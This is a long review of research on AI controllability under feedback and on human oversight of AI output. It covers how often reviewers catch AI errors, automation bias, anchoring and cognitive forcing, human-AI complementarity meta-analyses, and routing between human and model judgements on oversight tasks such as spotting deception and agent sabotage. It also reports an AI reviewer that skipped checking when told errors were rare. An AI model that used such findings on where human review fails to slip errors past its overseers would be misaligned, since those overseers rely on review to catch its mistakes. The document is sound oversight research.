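They assembled three kinds of task from existing datasets, 480 of each. Exact-length tasks set a word count between 10 and 500 and required a few specific words or phrases. Lexical tasks required certain words to appear, sometimes in set positions or at the ends of sentences. Compositional tasks required a set number of sentences and also forbade certain words or limited sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every remaining fault, including how many words to add or remove. Each model could revise up to eight times, stopping at the first draft that met every requirement.

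The table shows the share of tasks that each of the 19 models completed.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, after revision | Lexical, after revision | Compositional, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
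| GLM-5.2 | 3.8% | 68.5% | 58.8% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8% | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 29.6% | 34.2% | 74.2% |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 0.8% | 20.4% | 30.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1.9% | 15.4% | 30.6% | 74.0% |
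| Qwen3 8B | 1.9% | 9.6% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.2% | 10.4% | 26.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.3% | 7.1% | 29.8% | 60.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 1.0% | 12.3% | 23.8% | 40.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.2% | 5.8% | 27.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The paper's title describes most of these models but not the top two. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never hit an exact length on its first draft but almost always did after feedback. Luck cannot explain this, because nine independent attempts with a 5.2% chance each would succeed at least once only about 38% of the time. For Qwen3 1.7B, nine attempts without feedback would have succeeded about as often as the attempts with feedback did.

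Even GPT-5.6 Sol usually needed more than one correction to meet an exact length. Its success rate rose to 32.4% after one revision, 63.0% after two, 84.3% after three and 96.0% after four, so a user who gave up after the first correction would find the model much less controllable than one who continued.

Better first drafts do not explain the gaps between models. Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave different models the same drafts to revise on 240 exact-length tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's completion rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than those of Qwen3 14B, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, and it completed more tasks when revising their drafts than when revising its own.

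To see how models respond to a single correction, the researchers kept a draft fixed and varied only the requested change in length. Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when asked to cut and add too few when asked to expand. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for any request between ten words fewer and twenty words more. These patterns carried over to new texts, so a user could in principle compensate for them, for instance by requesting 30 extra words to get 20. But using a model's own pattern to predict its edits during real revisions reduced the error by only 11% compared with assuming that all models respond alike.

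### Getting stuck

The model repeated an earlier draft exactly in 84.8% of failures on exact-length tasks, 78.7% on lexical tasks and 90.2% on compositional tasks. Models that had repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers adjusted for how far each draft still was from the target. But repetition may be a sign that the case was hard rather than the cause of the failure.

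Allowing more revisions rarely helped. The researchers continued 144 failed attempts, from six models, up to 32 revisions. Only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B, and another 19 reached the limit on text length.

They also tried deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its list of faults. On exact-length tasks where the model was repeating itself, this made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to produce a new draft next, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely. Final success rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points to 8.3% for GLM. With other models and tasks, the deletion sometimes made repetition worse. The old drafts are part of the problem, but models still often fail to make the right edit after they are removed.

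### Feedback on problems with a right answer

Correcting a wrong answer in mathematics may require a model to abandon its whole approach, whereas editing a text to 120 words requires no new insight. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can change their approach when given nearly ideal help. Whenever a model answered incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini compared its answer with the correct one, and with a full solution where available, and explained the mistake. Software masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The model could try again up to ten times.

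The five models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Their accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On the GPQA science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

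Detailed feedback clearly helped more than just telling a model that its answer was wrong. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's final score by 26.7 points on AIME, to 73.3%, and by 10.6 points on GPQA, to 96.5%. Both Claude models became almost perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no model scored above 20% when multiplying under the rules of base 16.

Another model, o4-mini, sorted the Claude models' remaining errors by cause. On four sets of questions, it attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to the Claude models' failure to use clear, accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faults in the feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options instead of eliminating them.

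Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tried to overcome this resistance to feedback by generating 25 answers in each round and discarding any that had already failed. Scores improved but stayed below the target. They found no sign that high confidence, familiar subject matter or long solutions caused the resistance, and different models kept failing on different questions. They could not identify the cause.

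Both studies found repeated wrong answers and early gains that faded in many models. Their results differ for the best models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much older than Claude Opus 5, and the tasks are not comparable. A list of missing words almost fully specifies the next edit, while a model given an explanation of a mathematical error still has to work out most of the solution. The near-perfect scores of 2026 therefore don't show that the older problem has gone away on hard questions.

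In both studies, an outside check also stopped the model once its answer was right, so the model could not go on to replace it with a wrong one. In the terms used for human review, the false correction rate was zero by design. A user who isn't sure of the right answer cannot guarantee this.

### Reaching a value and holding it

Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees apply only to the chosen inputs, measure and starting points. A model whose formality can be controlled after neutral openings may not be controllable after an hour of joking with the user. Being able to control one property also does not imply being able to control several at once. Ten bins each for formality, length and reading level make up to 1,000 combinations, and the number of conversations needed grows accordingly.

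A larger gap is whether the model can keep a value after reaching it. A thermostat, for example, has to hold a room at 20 °C, not just pass through that temperature on the way to 25 °C. Jiang, Liu and colleagues stopped at the first successful draft, so their results do not show whether the text would still have 120 words after the user asked for a different ending.

Tests on the strongest models of late 2026 could settle much of this if they covered three kinds of target: a word count, a quality such as formality rated by both people and two independent scoring programs, and hard problems with known answers. The starting points should include conversations that push the model away from the requested output. For each request, researchers would record the tracking error after every turn, then ask for an unrelated change and measure the error again.

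The tests would also need comparison groups. Some runs would get full feedback, some only the word "wrong", and some the same number of fresh attempts with no feedback. Another group would get slightly inaccurate measurements, since real ones often are. Sample size matters too, because even GPT-5.6 Sol's 480 successes out of 480 on compositional tasks are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6%.

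If leading models hit and held all three kinds of target with full feedback, the main obstacle to control would be measuring the right thing. If they managed word counts but stopped improving on hard problems, better measurement alone would not be enough. If they did well only when the reported measurement was exact, the results would be weak evidence about ordinary use, where the measurement often comes from a person who may have missed the error.

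## How often do people catch an AI's errors?

Feedback can correct a model only if someone notices that its output is wrong. People corrected between 8% and 58% of the AI's wrong answers in the experiments where this share can be calculated. Much of that variation comes from differences between the tasks, but the experiments also suggest causes that an employer could change.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

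*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an unusually direct test, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

In the last block, the AI had 0% reliability, meaning it was wrong every time, so every right answer came from a physician who had overruled it. Physicians therefore caught about 58% of its errors in that block. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues there, which may have made the cases harder.

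At the start of the experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians only about 81%, so the physicians must have replaced some of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. They did this to about 10% of its correct answers if they caught none of its errors, and to about 21% if they caught them all.

Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned the decline unprompted, and when the researchers asked directly, only 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it. A physician can overrule individual answers without keeping count of them. An organisation that logs thousands of decisions could spot the change more easily, and according to Neely, the researchers recommend controls of that kind.

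This was a laboratory task on one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice, which should have made the decline easier to notice. But its reliability fell as the session went on, so tiredness may explain part of the drop in participants' accuracy. A group that classified the same sounds without an AI would help separate the effect of tiredness from that of the AI's failure, but Neely describes only groups that had one.

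### Deciding before seeing the answer

One group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who oversee agents. It did not improve performance. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The study had only 48 physicians in total, so the gap may be due to chance, but the result does not support the technique.

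Earlier results were better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others got the advice in a way meant to make them think first, such as after a wait. A comparison group had no AI. The table shows which ingredient people picked as highest in carbohydrate when the AI's advice was wrong.

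| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | – |
| Advice with an explanation | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 57% compared with 56% for advice with an explanation, so people must have done worse on the questions where the advice was good. Judging from the averages, they chose correctly on about 67% of those questions, compared with about 72% in the explanation group. These figures are rough because the paper adjusts each average separately, but they suggest that cognitive forcing made people somewhat more sceptical of all advice.

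Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the method on longer text. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft by GPT-4o, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a step were different, some had to do both, and a control group did neither.

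People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered the what-if questions. But no group differed significantly from the control group, either in the faulty drafts it accepted or in the good drafts it rejected. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions exercise works best rests on the comparison between the two exercises, so it is not evidence that either one beats ordinary review. (An adjusted analysis in the same paper gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy. It also reverses which tasks were hardest, so one of the two analyses may contain a coding error.)

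*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, of 373 people, in which three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The interventions did least for people with a low "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys demanding thought.

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. This helps only if their own answer is reliable enough and they are willing to keep it when the two differ. In the meal task, people working alone were right about half the time on the questions the AI got wrong, so their own answers could have corrected some of its errors. When reviewers would do little better than guessing, their own answers are a poor check on the AI's.

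Reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which design works. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study found the what-if questions more helpful, but the group that answered them accepted more faulty drafts than any other group.

### Staying close to the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) measured it in 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. Half the teachers saw an exercise with four of its five answers right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The rest saw one with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was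 too lenient. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were right, so working out the fair mark took no expertise.

The researchers also randomly told teachers that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the fair one. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be 3 points away.

| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
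|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. The AI label added 0.3 points (22%) to the distance, after adjustment for differences among teachers. The label made no significant difference for the lenient mark.

The paper focuses mainly on the label, but anchoring was the larger problem. Even when the mark came from a colleague, teachers moved it only about half of the way to the fair mark when it was too harsh, and just over a third of the way when it was too lenient. Some may have had reasons for this, as teachers commented after the experiment that a mark should take illness and learning difficulties into account.

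Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer to a harsh AI because its harshness makes it seem competent. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks. They also report that teachers on average rated the human marker as more able in both cases, which fits poorly with this explanation.

In experiments with chatbots, people mostly accept the chatbot's errors. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes an experiment by Shaw and Nave, who gave people reasoning problems that tempt them into a quick wrong answer. One group could consult a chatbot as often as they liked, without knowing that it would sometimes give a confident-sounding wrong answer. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, the experiment had 359 participants. People who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones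 79.8% of the time. People with access to the chatbot also felt surer of their answers, even when it was wrong (PsyPost, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*), which gave them little reason to check.

Training in AI does not remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases and could choose whether to consult a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, average accuracy was 84.9% when the model's suggestions were free of errors and 73.3% when the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. If the planted errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 23 percentage points. Some of that fall comes from losing good advice, which the comparison group had,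 and not from being misled by bad advice.

### Checking less when errors seem rare

Lijo found in *Counting the Bandages* that an AI reviewer misses more errors when it is told that errors are rarer than they really are. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked nine-figure business briefs written by a smaller Claude model and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time.

Twelve of the 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer corrected all 12 when the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, but only 3 when the prompt gave the rate as 3%. With the 3% prompt, it looked up nothing in 29 of the briefs.

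This is because the prompt assigned 3 minutes to each lookup and a 600-minute penalty to each missed error. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes. At an error rate of 3%, skipping the check loses 0.03 × 600 = 18 minutes on average, so skipping looks sensible. At 30%, it loses 180 minutes. The reviewer followed this calculation closely, and in most reviews it checked either everything or nothing.

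The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, and it missed errors only in briefs where it had not looked. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. With the warning, the reviewer corrected 5 of the 12 errors, and in 26 of the 40 briefs it called the rate unverified but checked nothing.

People rarely know the costs this exactly, so the size of the effect may differ for them, but its direction is probably the same. Human inspectors also miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and some users describe the same change in their own habits.

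Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 24% said they rarely or never did. A quarter described comparing the output with other sources, mostly through search engines and websites. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the tool. Others said checking defeats the purpose of using AI, because they use it to save time.

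About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. People who check this way catch absurd answers but miss omissions and plausible inventions, such as a made-up case citation.

The survey measured what people say they do, which may be more than they actually do, and it did not measure how many errors they find. It shows that general warnings have limited value. Most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes and disliked messages that repeated this. They preferred messages that told them to double-check, and some wanted to know how to do it quickly.

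### Tiredness and fluent writing

Two other common explanations have less support. One is fatigue. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention makes it likely that tired reviewers miss more errors, but none of these experiments isolated fatigue. In the heart-sound experiment, the physicians got more tired as the AI got worse, so the two effects can't be separated. Each Greek teacher marked only one suggested grade, so that experiment couldn't show whether reliance on AI changes over many reviews. Goulas and colleagues point out that fatigue could either increase reliance on AI or prompt people to judge more independently. Researchers could measure its effect by showing the same errors to some reviewers early in a session and to others late.

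Fluent writing might also hide errors. Sánchez argues that older medical instruments, such as a laboratory analyser, give a number that the doctor has to interpret, while an AI system often supplies the interpretation too. The doctor then has to find the fault in a finished piece of reasoning. Shaw and Nave's chatbot sounded confident when it was wrong, but that doesn't show that people believed it because it sounded confident. To test that, researchers would have to present the same wrong answer in both confident and hesitant wording.

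There is better evidence that more explanation from the AI does not reliably help people catch its errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* gave physicians answers from a language model, some of them biased towards a wrong diagnosis. After a biased answer, physicians' second attempts were often no better than their first, and sometimes worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, although the estimates are very imprecise. The physicians also tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor. They seem to have sensed a problem that they could not correct, so their ratings alone would overstate how much their oversight protected against errors.

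Explanations can help people catch an AI's errors if they make its answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. A link to the exact page of a judgment may therefore help a lawyer more than a paragraph on why the judgment applies.

### Differences between reviewers

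An average catch rate can hide large differences in skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports a study that gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared human judgements with those of six facial recognition systems. People varied widely in their ability to tell faces apart, and the systems agreed most with the highest scorers.

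The study measured skill and agreement, not how many of the systems' errors people caught. But someone worse at the task than the system is unlikely to know when to overrule it. David Dobolyi, the study's lead author, says that organisations need to measure a reviewer's skill, as they would a model's. Even skilled reviewers might miss many errors if they judge faces much as the system does.

The final error rate depends heavily on the reviewer's skill. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and two reviewers each change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The reviewer who catches 90% of the AI's errors lowers the error rate to 5.5%, while the one who catches 30% raises it to 11.5%. Neither is close to their average catch rate of 60%, and the result for any one case depends on which of them reviews it.

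In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who enjoy demanding thought and people who are good at solving unfamiliar problems rejected more of the AI's wrong answers, while people with more trust in technology accepted more of them. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who were confident with technology and had no significant effect on the rest, though it is uncertain whether the two groups really differ.

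### Right answers that reviewers make wrong

Few experiments report a false correction rate, and some cannot measure one. Every mark that Goulas and colleagues showed teachers was wrong, so the teachers could not wrongly change a correct one. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions, but gives no rate.

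Three of the experiments allow an estimate, though most of these figures come from combining published averages:

| Experiment | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | about 58%, when the AI was always wrong | 10% to 21%, when the AI was 90% reliable |
| Meals, advice with an explanation | 8% | about 28% |
| Meals, cognitive forcing | 27% | about 33% |
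| Reasoning problems with a chatbot | at most 20% | about 7% |

The chatbot's users rejected few right answers. Even so, by the break-even formula for human review, they would reduce errors only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 27% of the time. That threshold is a best case because it assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. In the meal experiment, when the advice was wrong, people gave a different wrong answer more than a quarter of the time.

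However, the people solving puzzles or choosing food were not professional reviewers. They worked for a small payment, and nobody would hold them responsible for an error. The physicians had relevant training, but they worked on a single kind of case with no patient present. Professional reviewers may be more careful because their mistakes have consequences, or less careful because they have many more cases to review.

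Lijo's AI reviewer checked every figure in 20 correct briefs and altered none of the briefs. Twenty are too few to show that it never would, since a reviewer that wrongly alters nearly 14% of correct briefs could still produce that result. False corrections are probably rarest in work like this, where comparing a figure with a published account leaves little room for opinion, and most common where a reviewer has to weigh one judgement against another.

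### What a field study would have to measure

None of these experiments followed people doing their normal work with a current AI system over several months. Such a study would need to save each unedited AI output and the reviewer's final version. Independent experts would then judge both versions without knowing which was which. They would have to examine the outputs the reviewer accepted as well as those the reviewer changed, because the missed errors are all in the accepted ones.

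Researchers could use this to calculate how many errors reviewers noticed, repaired and introduced. They should count severe errors and omissions separately. They should also use computer logs to time each review instead of asking the reviewers how long it took. Lijo points out that software developers in an earlier study were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

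If an AI is wrong in 2% of its outputs, experts would have to examine about 4,800 outputs to find the roughly 96 errors needed to estimate the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. Comparing individual reviewers would require many more. Planted errors would take less work and could show whether a reviewer's attention declines from month to month. But they may be easier to spot than natural errors, so the study would need some of both.

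Researchers could test what affects the catch rate by randomly varying the conditions of review. Some reviewers would record their own judgement first, some would be told the AI's measured error rate, and all would see comparable cases at different points in a shift. People should do some of the work without AI, to show what they would have got right unaided, and some AI outputs should go out unreviewed. If reviewed outputs had fewer severe errors than unreviewed ones, review would be worth keeping even at a modest catch rate. Otherwise, the employer would do better to send reviewers only the cases where they know more than the system.

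## Does a person with an AI do better than either alone?

In one experiment, people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's predictions, but the AI alone was the most accurate, at 73%. The same researchers also ran the experiment with pictures of birds. There, people with the AI did better than either alone, scoring 90%, compared with 81% for people and 73% for the AI.

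Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe both results and distinguish two tests. A person and an AI show augmentation if together they do better than the person alone. They show synergy, which other researchers call complementarity, if together they do better than either one alone. The combination showed only augmentation on hotel reviews but showed both on birds.

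The first test is weak because a person can pass it without contributing anything. Suppose someone who judges 55% of the reviews correctly on their own copies the AI's answers on a random half of them. Their score rises to 64%, but copying every answer would have raised it to 73%. The first test is still relevant where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide, because using the AI alone is not an option.

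The second test is slightly biased against the combination. Suppose a person and an AI would each score 70% in the long run, and an experiment measures each score with a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two measured scores will average about 71.7%, so a combination that truly scores 71% would tend to fail the test even though it is better than either alone.

### What two meta-analyses found

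The 2024 paper is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that was not generative. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but they scored worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The table shows how that second comparison varied.

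| Experiments | Combination minus the better of the two (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Only three experiments divided the task between them in advance.

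The last two rows partly follow from arithmetic. Someone who ignored the AI would match the better of the two when people are better at the task, and do worse than the better of the two when the AI is. This could explain the losses but not the gains. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. This explanation fits the bird and hotel results, but they did not test it directly.

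Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026, the analysis included 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The results were similar: people with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Excluding eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

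The first comparison uses 451 experiments, but the second uses only 54. Nearly nine in ten experiments on generative AI therefore could not show whether the AI would have done better by itself. Many of the experiments probably also used models well behind the best of late 2026, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers.

Human-AI combinations did better in experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of a task. This supports the earlier suggestion about creative work, but only weakly, because Vaccaro and colleagues examined many such features without correcting for the number of comparisons. The automated method could also have introduced errors. When a second AI model checked 30 papers at each stage, it agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results.

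### How much a perfect choice would gain

Combining a person with an AI can fail because the two make the same mistakes, or because nobody can tell which of them is right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They assembled 3,957 items from eight sets of questions, most related to AI oversight. For example, people had to decide whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task.

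The researchers recruited 416 raters online and collected 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each item unaided, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common answer among the three counted as the people's answer. The main AI was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models. The researchers chose question sets on which both people and AI made many mistakes, because combining their answers would otherwise have added little.

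Unaided people were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The table divides all the items by who was right.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because using the people's answer on those items would correct an error by the AI. The 15.5% is the risk, because using the people's answer there would replace a right answer with a wrong one. A router is a rule that chooses whose answer to use. A perfect router would pick a right answer whenever either source had one, so its accuracy would be

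AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Its gain over the better source always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which here is 12.7 points.

The overlap in errors removed much of the possible gain. If people's errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, both would have been wrong on only 13% of items, and a perfect router would have scored 87%.

Some of the opportunity is probably luck, too. Many of the items were choices between two options, though some had more possible answers. On a two-option question, someone tossing a coin would be right on half of the AI's errors. If all the items had been of that kind, a coin would have given an opportunity of about 17 points, more than the people did. No real router could use that opportunity, because nothing distinguishes a coin's right answers from its wrong ones.

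On the test items, a perfect choice between people and a model would have scored 78% to 79%, compared with 74.9% for a perfect choice between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Shi and colleagues conclude that people's judgements complement a model's better than a second model's do. This comparison has the same problem, because a partner that guesses more often can also score well on this measure.

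Some of the differences were clearly systematic, however. On one group of household tasks, Sonnet accepted a task that people refused in 63 cases, and the people were right in 48 of them. Sonnet also flagged as deceptive 31 honest reports about insider trading that people judged correctly, while people made the reverse mistake only twice. A router could in principle learn patterns like these.

### Help that made people repeat the AI's errors

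In one form of help, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid Sonnet's confidence so that people would not simply pick the answer with the highest confidence.

| People's accuracy | Unaided | With Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

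When Sonnet helped people, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. The share of all items that Sonnet got wrong and people got right fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so even someone who always picked the better of the two answers would have scored only about 72%.

In the other form of help, Gemini divided each item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on items that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The method was meant to direct people to the uncertain parts of a task, but in the set of questions about world cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the smaller questions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

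One item asked which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The preferred reply ended with a question about a film the user had watched. All three unaided people chose that reply. Both AI systems treated the film as irrelevant because the earlier conversation was missing, and all six people who had the systems' help chose the other reply.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study between July and August 2026, and no records show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people answered the household robot questions unaided, compared with 21 and 43 in the two assisted groups. Some of the difference could therefore come from who took part. But chance differences in ability between the groups would normally raise or lower accuracy on all items. With both forms of help, accuracy rose on items the model got right and fell on items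 it got wrong, as would happen if people were following the AI.

The effect on overall accuracy varied widely between tasks. Both kinds of help raised it by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that often require a web search, which the assistant could not do.

### Choosing whose answer to use

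An imperfect router can still improve accuracy if, on the items it sends to people, they are right and the AI wrong more often than the reverse. Across all the items where exactly one of them was right, the people were right 45% of the time, so sending items to people at random would lower accuracy. The router has to find a group of items where that share is above 50%.

Shi and colleagues first tried routers based on confidence, using either the AI's stated confidence or the agreement among five of its answers, sometimes together with the people's own confidence. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, adjustment and human-AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better source. That figure favors the routers, because the researchers picked the best rule after seeing the test results.

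There were some small gains that the average doesn't show. One rule raised accuracy over all the test items from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%, so the rule captured less than a tenth of the available gain.

Confidence only weakly predicts who is right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time (chance is 50%). Agreement among the people was higher for the right one 64% of the time. Confident errors cause the most trouble. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases where people were right, and the router kept Sonnet's answer in all 39. One router learned to choose Gemini's answer for every item, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

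A model's activations might contain more information than its stated confidence. The researchers tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. One probe read the activations at the end of Qwen's answer and predicted whether the answer was right. Another read them before Qwen answered and predicted whether people would do better. The table shows accuracy on the test items.

| Question set | Qwen | People | Router reading the answer | Router reading the question | Perfect router |
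|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot replies | 41.0% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 45.1% | 62.1% |
| Reasoning | 40.3% | 39.9% | 40.3% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| World cultures | 61.5% | 71.2% | – | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Facts that need a search | 7.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Deceptive messages | 36.9% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Treating groups differently | 48.3% | 37.9% | 46.6% | 44.8% | 65.5% |
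| Household robot safety | 76.9% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Sabotage by AI agents | 63.8% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 83.8% |

Neither router consistently beat both sources, and where one did, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The router that read the question often matched the people's score because it sent 95.8% of items to them. Over all eight sets, the few items it sent to Qwen added only 13 right answers in more than 3,100 items. It was trained on only 794 questions, so more training data might help. Two other methods, which fine-tuned parts of Qwen to estimate its own accuracy, did no better overall.

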